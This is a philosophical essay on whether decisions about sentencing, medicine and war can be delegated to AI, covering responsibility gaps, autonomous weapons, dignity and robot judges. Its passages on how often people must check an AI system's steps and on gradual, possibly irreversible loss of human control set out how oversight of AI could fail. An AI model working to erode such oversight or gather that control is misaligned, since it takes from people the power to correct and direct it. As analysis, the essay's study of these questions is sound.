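The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. He denies that this gives those people a right to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people subject to it, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Accuracy still matters in his theory, because he thinks democracy must do better than choosing at random.

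A machine with a public record might avoid the disagreement about experts, just as anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather instead of taking it on trust. But such a record could not settle who should sentence the bookkeeper, because someone who thinks prison is for deterrence might not accept a program designed to reform offenders, even if it reformed them very well.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to machines. In his view, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directions than by deciding for yourself. An accurate enough machine could meet that condition. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. A defender of Estlund can argue that making a country's laws is another such matter.

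John Danaher took up Estlund's problem in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is government that relies on algorithms to collect information and to make or steer decisions. If public decisions have better and worse answers, and algorithms find the better ones more often, it seems legitimate to give algorithms power. Citizens may then be governed by a process they cannot understand or take part in. Danaher considered resisting such systems or accommodating them, through human review or by improving people's abilities, but doubted that either approach would fully work. His worry about understanding applies much more to a neural network than to ASSYST, the sentencing program whose every step a lawyer can trace.

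Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, try to specify which powers people must keep. They begin with checking. A monitor that reads only a system's own records cannot always tell whether the system still pursues its goal, just as nobody can tell from a bibliography alone whether every paper listed in it exists. The monitor also needs information from outside, and needs it more often when the system is less reliable. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this lower bound at τ or above, people can leave at most L* = ln τ / ln p steps between checks, rounded down. With τ = 0.5, this allows 13 steps when p is 0.95 and 68 when p is 0.99.

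The need for checks therefore shrinks as machines improve, and Li and colleagues accept that other machines can do much of the checking. But they hold that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's purposes. They reach this conclusion by considering only systems that serve human purposes, and by defining a system's goal as whatever an authorised person or institution lays down. Anyone who thinks a wise machine should choose our purposes would reject that starting point. The paper's mathematics does not prove the conclusion, because outside information can come from a sensor or a database as well as from a person.

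### Authorising a machine

One answer to Estlund's question is that we made the machine boss. Legislatures let courts decide cases that legislators might have decided differently. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the government sets an inflation target and the bank sets interest rates to meet it. Few people think this ended British self-government. A legislature could likewise set a machine's purpose and let it decide particular cases.

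Judges and central bankers can be questioned and dismissed. Deciding who would answer for a machine's decisions is a separate problem. Comparing a machine to these officials also assumes that people can take back the power they give it. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can repeal the Act.

A legal right to withdraw authority may be worth little in practice. Suppose a program has passed sentence in a country's courts for twenty years. To take the work back, the country would need judges who could still do it, and evidence of the program's faults that did not come from the program. Engineers would have to make the change take effect in a running system, and Li and colleagues leave open whether an authorised change of goal would do so. Legislators would also have to be independent of the company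 that supplied the program. To prepare, the country could have judges decide a random tenth of cases unaided, which would maintain their skills and provide decisions to compare with the program's. A law could also make the program's authority lapse every five years unless the legislature renewed it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to fear that such precautions would fail together. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work and pay taxes. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits could afford to influence its laws. The overall loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible even if each grant of power might look sensible and reversible. This is a prediction from incentives, since no society has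 yet delegated so much. It applies more strongly to an economy run by machines than to one hospital's prognosis program.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. It also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay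 he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Someone who expects a handover may therefore strongly oppose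 it.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI a terrible idea but had mixed views on letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accepted that some uses might need limits, including AI that builds its successors with too little supervision. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he compared the issue with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently, a view Estlund would share.

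Amodei also accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that the two sides may be closer than they sound, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still think it imperative to build smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

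Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination. His remark about life-critical cases can be read as referring to tasks like driving. An AI system that distributed a country's resources would be much closer to governing it, although he raised this only as one possible future. Sentencing is harder to classify. The judge has a defined job, to sentence one bookkeeper for one fraud. But federal law lists several purposes of punishment, including deterrence and rehabilitation, without ranking them, so whoever chooses between 24 and 36 months also decides how much each purpose should count.

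## Who answers for a decision made by a machine

Suppose a sentencing program misreads a figure in a bookkeeper's file and adds two years to the sentence. The bookkeeper will want to know who is responsible, but the word has several senses. People are causally responsible if their actions helped bring about the harm, as those of a clerk who scanned the file badly may have. They are liable if a law or contract makes them pay for the harm or accept a penalty, sometimes even when they were not at fault. They are blameworthy if they did wrong without an excuse, which makes it fair to resent them. They are answerable if others are entitled to ask for their reasons and receive a reply.

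Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give an example in which a person is answerable for damage without having caused it or deserving blame. You borrow a friend's car, park it safely and watch a passing driver scrape it. Your friend may still ask you what happened, and you ought to help with the police report. Vallor and Vierkant follow the philosopher Antony Duff in also counting an apology, a remedy or a change of conduct as ways of answering.

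Blame is harder to justify than answerability. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* sets out the two conditions philosophers usually place on blame. The person must have known the relevant facts, or reasonably be expected to have known them, and must have had some power over the outcome. A doctor who passes on an AI system's cancer diagnosis without being able to tell how the system reached it may not meet either condition.

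### Machines that learn

It is usually clear who is to blame when an ordinary machine causes harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle. If it burns the house down during normal use, the owner is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An instruction manual divides responsibility in the same way for more complicated machines, because the manufacturer hands control to the user by describing what the machine will do.

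Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child and injures him. The parents did not know it would gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it to. Someone who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves, and if the machine goes on learning after its sale, even those tests go out of date. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He did not think people would give up such machines, so he thought law and morality would need a new way to deal with the gap.

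Developers now fix the connection strengths of most models before release, so fewer machines learn in use than Matthias expected. His point about training still holds, but he concludes too quickly that if nobody could predict a particular accident, nobody had control. A company that sells fast, heavy robots to families with toddlers can predict that some of them will knock a child over. Matthias admits in a footnote that such machines are statistically predictable, but dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against error. Some of the best replies to him start from this statistical predictability.

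### Sparrow's elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument runs:

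1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone is justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon decides.
3. The commander who sends it is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the weapon.
5. Nobody else could be.
6. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least we owe an enemy. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically cause such deaths.

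A weapon's programmers are responsible if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

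The commander is the more natural person to hold responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts responsibility for shells that land off target, and Sparrow agrees that the same applied to the autonomous weapons of 2007. He thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence the choice but do not determine it. In his view, it would be unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's decision.

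Sparrow holds that a weapon, like anything else, can be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Dismantling the aircraft would punish it only if it could suffer enough that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow did not expect machines to meet that standard in the foreseeable future. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions the philosopher Christian List's contrary view that AI systems could be responsible in the way that organisations are. Champagne and Tonkens had already answered a similar comparison in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), arguing that a fine works on a company because it costs the people in the company money, and there are no people inside a robot.

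Sparrow's argument would still apply if autonomous weapons were more accurate than soldiers and committed far fewer crimes, because there would be nobody to try for the crimes they did commit.

### Tolerable risk

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully answer for them. This comparison may undermine his argument. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, as is giving a learner driver the car keys and staying at home. If an autonomous weapon is not competent to choose targets, the people who sent it are to blame for what it does.

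A good autonomous weapon might kill the wrong person very rarely, and then sending it need not be negligent. Simpson and Müller argue that a wrongful death in such a case need not be anyone's fault. They compare the weapon to a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, it may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Similarly, a drug company may owe compensation to someone who hallucinates after taking its malaria pills, even if the company did nothing wrong in selling them.

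Simpson and Müller propose that regulators decide how reliable a weapon must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was built for. If all three did so and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. They accept such deaths only if the weapon exposes enemy civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an army of people would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

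Simpson and Müller don't rely on the total number of deaths, because a policy can reduce the total unfairly. Suppose 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Those people could reasonably object. Simpson and Müller think enemy civilians could not object in this way to a good autonomous weapon, because it would lower their risk too, even though the soldiers it replaced would gain more.

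This assumes that people would otherwise have fought the same war. An army that does not have to risk its own soldiers may start wars it would have avoided, and the civilians in those wars would otherwise have been at peace. Simpson and Müller mention this danger as a separate objection, but it also undermines their claim that the civilians are safer.

### What the commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects Sparrow's third premise. On his definition, commanders control an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a civilian each time it patrols a certain road. The commander does not control whether a civilian dies, because on most patrols none does. But the commander controls whether people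 on the road face that risk, since they face it only if the drone flies. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility, even when the weapon fails to carry out its orders.

He is right that the commander controls the risk, but that makes the commander responsible for something other than what Sparrow had in mind. If the risk was justified, the commander acted no worse on the patrol that killed someone than on the others. The commander can explain to the relatives why the drone was there, and so is answerable but not to blame. Had a soldier shot the surrendering prisoners, the soldier would have been to blame, and the commander would have had to answer for sending the soldier. When a machine kills them, the commander still has to answer for sending it, but no one is to blame.

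Some philosophers think the problem has little to do with machines. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes three managers who agree to cut pay only if three conditions hold, and who vote on each condition separately. Each manager believes that a different condition fails, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead although all three managers opposed it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps attributed to AI are all group problems of this sort. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, finds an answer in the military chain of command. With a chain of command, investigators know where to look, but they may not find anyone at fault.

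Daniel Tigard denies that machines create a responsibility gap at all. Vallor and Vierkant report that he compares autonomous systems to dogs that bite. People don't treat such a dog as a wrongdoer, but they know what to do about it, and they can likewise demand that an autonomous system do better in future. Tigard shows that people can always demand something after a machine does harm, but demanding improvement doesn't give Sparrow what he wanted, which was someone to put on trial.

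### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or general sign a "blank check", agreeing as a condition of office to take the blame, or the praise, for whatever autonomous weapons do. A ship's captain already accepts blame for the acts of subordinate officers, even when no clear chain of causes connects the captain to those acts. They argue that consent makes this arrangement fair, whereas picking a scapegoat would be unfair. If nobody is willing to sign, they say, the army should not use the weapons.

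Suppose a general signs a promise to answer for a weapon with an excellent record, and it bombs surrendering soldiers in circumstances no test could have anticipated. The general now has to explain what happened, resign and perhaps go to prison. But the promise can't make the general guilty of wrongdoing. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence, a court would refuse, because punishment is for the person who committed the crime. A general who had ignored bad test results would deserve blame with or without the promise. The promise adds liability and a duty to answer. Both are valuable, because a general who may lose office over a weapon will examine its test results carefully. The example of a ship's captain seems to show more than this because captains normally train and supervise their crews. An admiral who had signed for a ship without ever seeing it would be more like its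 insurer.

Failing to foresee a harm is not always an excuse, since people sometimes choose not to know. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies this to doctors, using the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which a person culpably worsens their own knowledge. Adopting an opaque system might be such an act, because the doctor can no longer see what the diagnosis rests on. But refusing the system leaves the doctor with human biases and limits, so the paper concludes that doctors will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. That conclusion goes too far, because if both options leave doctors ignorant of something, it is not a fault to choose the one that harms fewer patients.

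### Gaps that may be welcome

John Danaher argued in "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) that people should sometimes want a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for what a machine decides. He calls a choice tragic if serious moral claims conflict and nobody can satisfy them all, as when two patients need the last ventilator. The doctor can pretend the answer was obvious, decide and live with the guilt, or pass the choice and the guilt to somebody else. A machine feels no guilt, so letting it choose could spare everyone. This only works if people accept that nobody is responsible and do not look for someone to blame.

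The relief would be real, but guilt can also be useful. A doctor who hated making that choice may press the hospital to buy another ventilator. Removing guilt is more dangerous in war, because many killings are avoidable. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that leaders may use machine outputs as "moral insulation", so that violence feels "technically authorized rather than personally owned". A commander who can leave the man by the truck alone may not face a tragic choice, and a machine that made killing him more comfortable would make it more likely. Danaher's argument is best confined to choices that nobody could have avoided. Even then, the hospital can be free of blame and still owe the family an explanation of how it allocated the ventilator.

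*When to fill responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) offers conditions for deciding which gaps matter. One is that filling the gap must achieve something worthwhile that nothing else would. If a public fund compensates the family and engineers correct the fault, anyone who still wants a person to take responsibility has to explain what more that would achieve.

### Someone who can be reproached

Vallor and Vierkant think that lack of knowledge and control cannot be the main problem with machines, because people often lack both when they make their own decisions. Hunger and tiredness influence people without their noticing, and people often invent reasons afterwards. We hold each other responsible anyway, and they think this is justified because it helps make people more responsible. They compare being responsible to mountain biking, since both are skills that people have to keep up. People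 keep up responsibility partly through each other's anger, gratitude and hurt. This works only on someone who is vulnerable to those reactions, who can feel ashamed, lose a patient's trust and want to do better.

Vallor and Vierkant describe two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one, a doctor misses the disease and can't say why, even in hindsight. In the other, the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system that a team of professionals checks only by sampling. The doctor may understand the mistake no better than the team does. But the first patient knows who must answer for it, and that patient's distress may lead the doctor to consult colleagues more often. The members of the team have never met the second patient, and each could reasonably think that answering is somebody else's job. Vallor and Vierkant then imagine that one medic invented,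 built and deployed the system alone. That medic might not understand the mistake either, but would plainly have to answer for it. Responsibility is unclear in the team's case because many people share the work, not because nobody can see inside the system.

A hospital could therefore address the loss by appointing one doctor to adopt the system's diagnoses, meet the patients and answer for mistakes. That doctor would need the power to change how the hospital uses the system. Otherwise the doctor would resemble the airline desk agent in another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples, who faces stranded passengers but can do almost nothing for them.

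One might object that correcting a model improves every copy of it, whereas reproaching a doctor improves only that doctor. Vallor and Vierkant reply that even if good conduct could be maintained some other way, people would lose the trust and self-understanding that come from answering to one another. They may well be right, but they do not show how large the loss is, and many patients would accept it for a lower chance of disability. Less would be lost in war, because the family of someone killed by a shell hardly ever meets the gunner.

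### One strike, four people

Suppose the man by the truck was delivering water, and an autonomous drone killed him. The developer had trained the drone's software on footage from another region. In tests, 2 per cent of the targets it chose were civilians. The tests all took place in daylight, and the developer warned of this in the manual. The developer controlled the training and the warning, but not where or when the army flew the drone.

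The official who bought the drone had read the manual. The official could have paid for tests at dusk or forbidden flights after sunset, but wanted the drone in service by spring and left the warning out of the army's instructions. The commander knew the 2 per cent figure and that fighters moved supplies along the road at dusk. The commander chose the road, the hours and the type of target, but did not know that nobody had tested the drone in poor light. The operator launched the drone and had eleven seconds to call it back after it selected the man. The operator's screen showed a man, a truck and a confidence score of 0.94.

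An officer who has to approve a strike may know little about how the recommendation was made. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes an officer with ninety seconds to approve a strike that an AI system has recommended. An ally supplied the model, and analysts the officer had never met spent sixteen hours building the case. The legal adviser had thirty seconds. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard the officer has to meet.

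All four people helped to cause the water carrier's death, and the state that flew the drone may be liable to his family. The official is clearly to blame, because the official knew about the risk and had the power to reduce it. The commander also deserves some blame if officers normally ask how a weapon was tested. There is no responsibility gap here, although an investigator who looked only at the operator's screen might think there was. But the official did create what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls an active responsibility gap, in which nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The tracing condition in one theory of meaningful human control is meant to prevent this by requiring someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

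Now suppose the developer did test the drone at dusk, the official passed on every warning, and the commander and operator took care. The man was one of the 2 per cent. If that error rate was acceptable, nobody is to blame. Himmelreich counts a case as a responsibility gap only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. A careful pilot could have mistaken the man for a fighter in that light without being to blame, so the drone may not have created a gap in blame.

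It may still have left a gap in what the family can be told. The commander can tell them why the army was watching the road and why it used a drone with that record. The developer can tell them how the software was trained to recognise fighters. But perhaps neither can tell them why the software selected him. A pilot could at least have given them a reason, even if incomplete or mistaken, and they could have asked whether it was good enough.

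## What is owed to the person decided about

Suppose the man by the truck was a fighter after all, and the drone killed him lawfully. There is then no mistake for anyone to answer for. Some writers hold that the army still wronged him, because no human decided that he should die. They say the same of a defendant whom a program sentences correctly. Writers usually say that such people are denied dignity, though they use the word in several senses.

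The claim appeals to opponents of autonomous weapons because better engineering can't refute it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends it over the argument that such weapons can't tell civilians from combatants, an argument that better technology might one day refute. That argument also implies that killing combatants with autonomous weapons is acceptable as long as civilians stay safe.

### Killing by algorithm

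Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues from the human rights to life and due process that each time an army uses force, a killing is legitimate only if a person has made an informed and considered decision about the life in question. Even if a machine could tell fighters from civilians better than any soldier, Asaro would use it only to advise soldiers. Nor is it enough for a person to be present, because someone who presses a button to approve a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton".

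Asaro extends the argument to courts, where due process is the right to question a rule, and its use in your case, before people who can understand the appeal. Asaro concludes that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes", however well they perform. But if a program heard the bookkeeper's objections, answered each one, and shortened the sentence when an objection was good, the bookkeeper would have questioned the rule and received a reply. Asaro says that no known system can weigh incompatible perspectives as a court does, but that claim was about the machines of 2012. To exclude every future machine, Asaro has to say that human judgement is part of what justice means, which is the point in dispute.

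Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful executions, distinguishes whether machines can select targets properly from whether they should (*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, 2017). He uses "dignity" to mean each person's claim to be treated as a separate and irreplaceable individual, never as an object. He thinks an autonomous weapon treats its target as an object to destroy.

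Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life if it makes judges impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because legislators can't know the circumstances of future cases. People who program a weapon also decide in advance about hypothetical targets. The comparison fits a weapon that fires at anyone carrying a rifle better than it fits a system that examines the particular scene. The fault of a mandatory penalty is that it ignores circumstances, and a good machine might take more of them into account than a frightened soldier would.

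Heyns also argues that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety when he could have earned a medal for shooting it down. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of such mercy, but he argues that human soldiers leave some room for hope and that a world without it would be bleaker. He adds that the side using the weapons loses dignity too, because its people no longer make a moral choice about each killing. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly argues that autonomous violence dehumanises those who inflict it as well as those who suffer it.

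### Mines, shells and bombs

If dignity requires someone to consider each person before killing them, most modern warfare violates it. A gunner who fires at map coordinates never sees the people there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it.

Sparrow, whose 2007 argument rested on the lack of anyone to hold responsible, addresses this problem in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to people, even killing them, must treat them as persons and not just as part of a situation. An autonomous weapon seems to break this relationship between persons, because nobody decides whether the target lives. But the weapon may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who launches a cruise missile probably doesn't know who they are either, and when soldiers lay a mine,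 its victim is not yet determined. If those weapons are compatible with respect, an autonomous weapon could be too. Sparrow notes that the comparison might instead make people less comfortable with mines.

He therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on shared understandings. Sparrow thinks that widespread revulsion at killer robots makes sending one a similar insult. He thinks this is enough to justify working for a treaty against them, but grants that it makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

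Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied, in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), that there is no real contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. They argue that if an army may send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect. This is persuasive for the three people near the house, since halving their risk of death is one way of taking their lives seriously. It applies less well to the fighter, whom the army means to kill either way.

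The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* lists among the critics of the dignity argument, worried that people use the word "dignity" to end discussions they should be having. He preferred to tie dignity to basic goods, such as freedom from severe pain and a minimum of self-respect. People who live under weapons that could strike at any moment may lose those goods, but they would lose them under piloted bombers too. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, opponents need to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity. They have struggled to agree on one.

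Opponents of autonomous weapons could accept that other weapons share the property they object to, and condemn mines as well. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though largely because the mines go on killing civilians after a war ends. Condemning artillery for the same property would rule out nearly all modern war, which few of these opponents intend.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "dignity" to mean both the manner of dying and the relationship between killer and killed. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, objects that soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* quotes him and replies that the issue is what moral agents owe each other, not how horrible the death is. Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility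 that precise weapons are better for dignity than older ones, which often left people to die slowly. That is a good point about the manner of dying, but it doesn't address Nagel's concern, which is with the relationship.

The drone's targeting used the man's appearance, his position and his truck, which is more information about him than a gunner would have used. This is awkward for anyone who says that the drone ignored him. Opponents can answer that this is the trouble, because only someone who can regard people as people should choose among them. That view is consistent, but it leads to the odd result that Purves and colleagues accepted about a landmine that spares children.

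### A judge who could be the defendant

In court, the person who decides usually meets the person decided about, so comparisons with artillery don't support automation there. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the defence of human judges based on machines' errors to "wear thin". They argue instead from democratic equality that those who judge should be open to judgement themselves, so that the participants could in some meaningful sense change places. A juror who convicts someone of fraud is bound by the same law and could one day be tried for breaking it. In their view, this makes the verdict an act of self-rule. Nobody can imprison a program, so they would accept robot judges only when the law also has robot defendants.

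Some existing courts fail a literal version of this test. US immigration judges must be citizens, and the government may not deport citizens, so no immigration judge faces the kind of order they give. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the judge might have been born elsewhere. But then the judge only imagines trading places with the defendant, and the defendant benefits only if the judge makes that effort.

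Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges need to be role-reversible, meaning that they could themselves be judged, but argues that this requirement is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. One such end could be restraint, since people who might suffer a punishment have a reason to keep it mild. Legislators who set a program's sentencing policy would have the same reason if the policy also applied to them.

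Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Judges who can picture themselves on trial may well be more lenient. But British monarchs, whom no court could try, have long pardoned criminals, so mercy does not require that the person showing it could face the same punishment.

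### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka explains dignity through the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are due simply as persons, whatever anyone thinks of their merits. Someone who decides about another person's life shows this respect by "bearing the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgement for this particular person while understanding what it will do to them. A judge who only reads out a sentence chosen by a program has not done that. Judges and doctors especially owe this respect because of their duties of care.

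Susienka complains, in part, that a program judges people by what is true of others like them, such as those from the same postcode, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". The second claim is too strong, because the doctor learns something important, though not everything, about the man on the ventilator from the four per cent estimate. Judges also generalise when they reflect that first offenders seldom reoffend, and so do the federal sentencing guidelines.

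It is harder to see how a program could supply recognition, at least if it has no regard for anyone. But the clerk who approves deportations at one a minute doesn't supply it either, and by Susienka's argument the clerk is wrong to turn a grave moment into paperwork. The argument supports a right to an attentive decision, which requires more than having a human make it.

Susienka thinks outsourcing also degrades the people who do it. Judges lose the habit of taking responsibility, and citizens lose what the philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility" for their society. Someone applying a law to a person in the room has to ask whether the law is right. Susienka mentions people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, the American law under which officials returned people who had escaped from slavery. A program could have applied the Act correctly thousands of times without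 anyone having to see the people being sent back. But many judges who hated slavery enforced the Act even with those people in front of them.

### A defendant who would prefer the machine

Suppose local judges sentence people of the bookkeeper's background more harshly than others, and the bookkeeper asks for a program that doesn't. Susienka grants that someone in this position might prefer an AI judge and would not rule out allowing it. If recognition is owed to the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper can presumably waive it. Federal defendants may already waive a jury, but only if the prosecution and the court agree, which suggests that the jury also serves the public. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say the same of a human judge, since their concern is how citizens govern each other. Susienka could also say it, because of the harm to citizens' sense of responsibility, but none of them could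 then claim to be protecting the bookkeeper.

Sparrow gives a reason to distrust such preferences. Some civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred American drone attacks to the Pakistani army's operations, which were far more destructive. Sparrow calls this consent coerced, because they faced death either way. He is right that their preference could not justify attacking them. But if an attack is going to happen and is otherwise justified, their preference is a good reason to choose one method over another. Likewise, the bookkeeper should not have to choose between a biased judge and a machine, but removing the machine would leave only the judge.

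The harm done by insisting on human decision-makers also depends on how much worse they decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges wrongly imprison six of every 100 defendants and a program wrongly imprisons two. Keeping the judges would give all 100 a human decision, but four more people would be wrongly imprisoned. Wrongful imprisonment is a serious failure of respect too. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, provided that people admit what they are giving up. On this view, dignity must be weighed against error, and a large enough difference in accuracy would outweigh it.

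### What public attitudes can prove

Sparrow's argument from convention makes public opinion part of the moral case. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) ran nine studies of how people view machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were averse to it, and their aversion was associated with a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Two of the studies found this aversion even when the decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more able to feel, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

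"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated how fair the procedure was. The experiments varied whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could understand how the judge reached the decision. People rated human judges as fairer overall. A hearing and an understandable decision made AI judges seem fairer, and in some conditions people rated an AI court as no less fair than a human one.

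The reasons for the gap matter more here than its size. If people shared Susienka's concern, we would expect them to doubt that an AI judge could understand the litigant's point of view. But Chen and colleagues found that human judges' advantage came more from the belief that they would decide accurately and consider the case thoroughly. Most of the resistance to robot courts may therefore be doubt about how well they work, which a good record could reduce.

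More recent work on other decisions, the survey by Friis and Riley and the moral-advice experiments by Meincke and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Nobody's liberty was at stake in either study, so people may want to keep human judges for longer than human advice columnists.

Public attitudes are good evidence for a social limit on delegation. They also matter in practice in court, because people are more willing to obey decisions they think came from a fair procedure. But they are poor evidence that delegation is wrong in itself. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI, but does not conclude that this would be right. An opponent of robot judges can't consistently accept only the polls that support their view.

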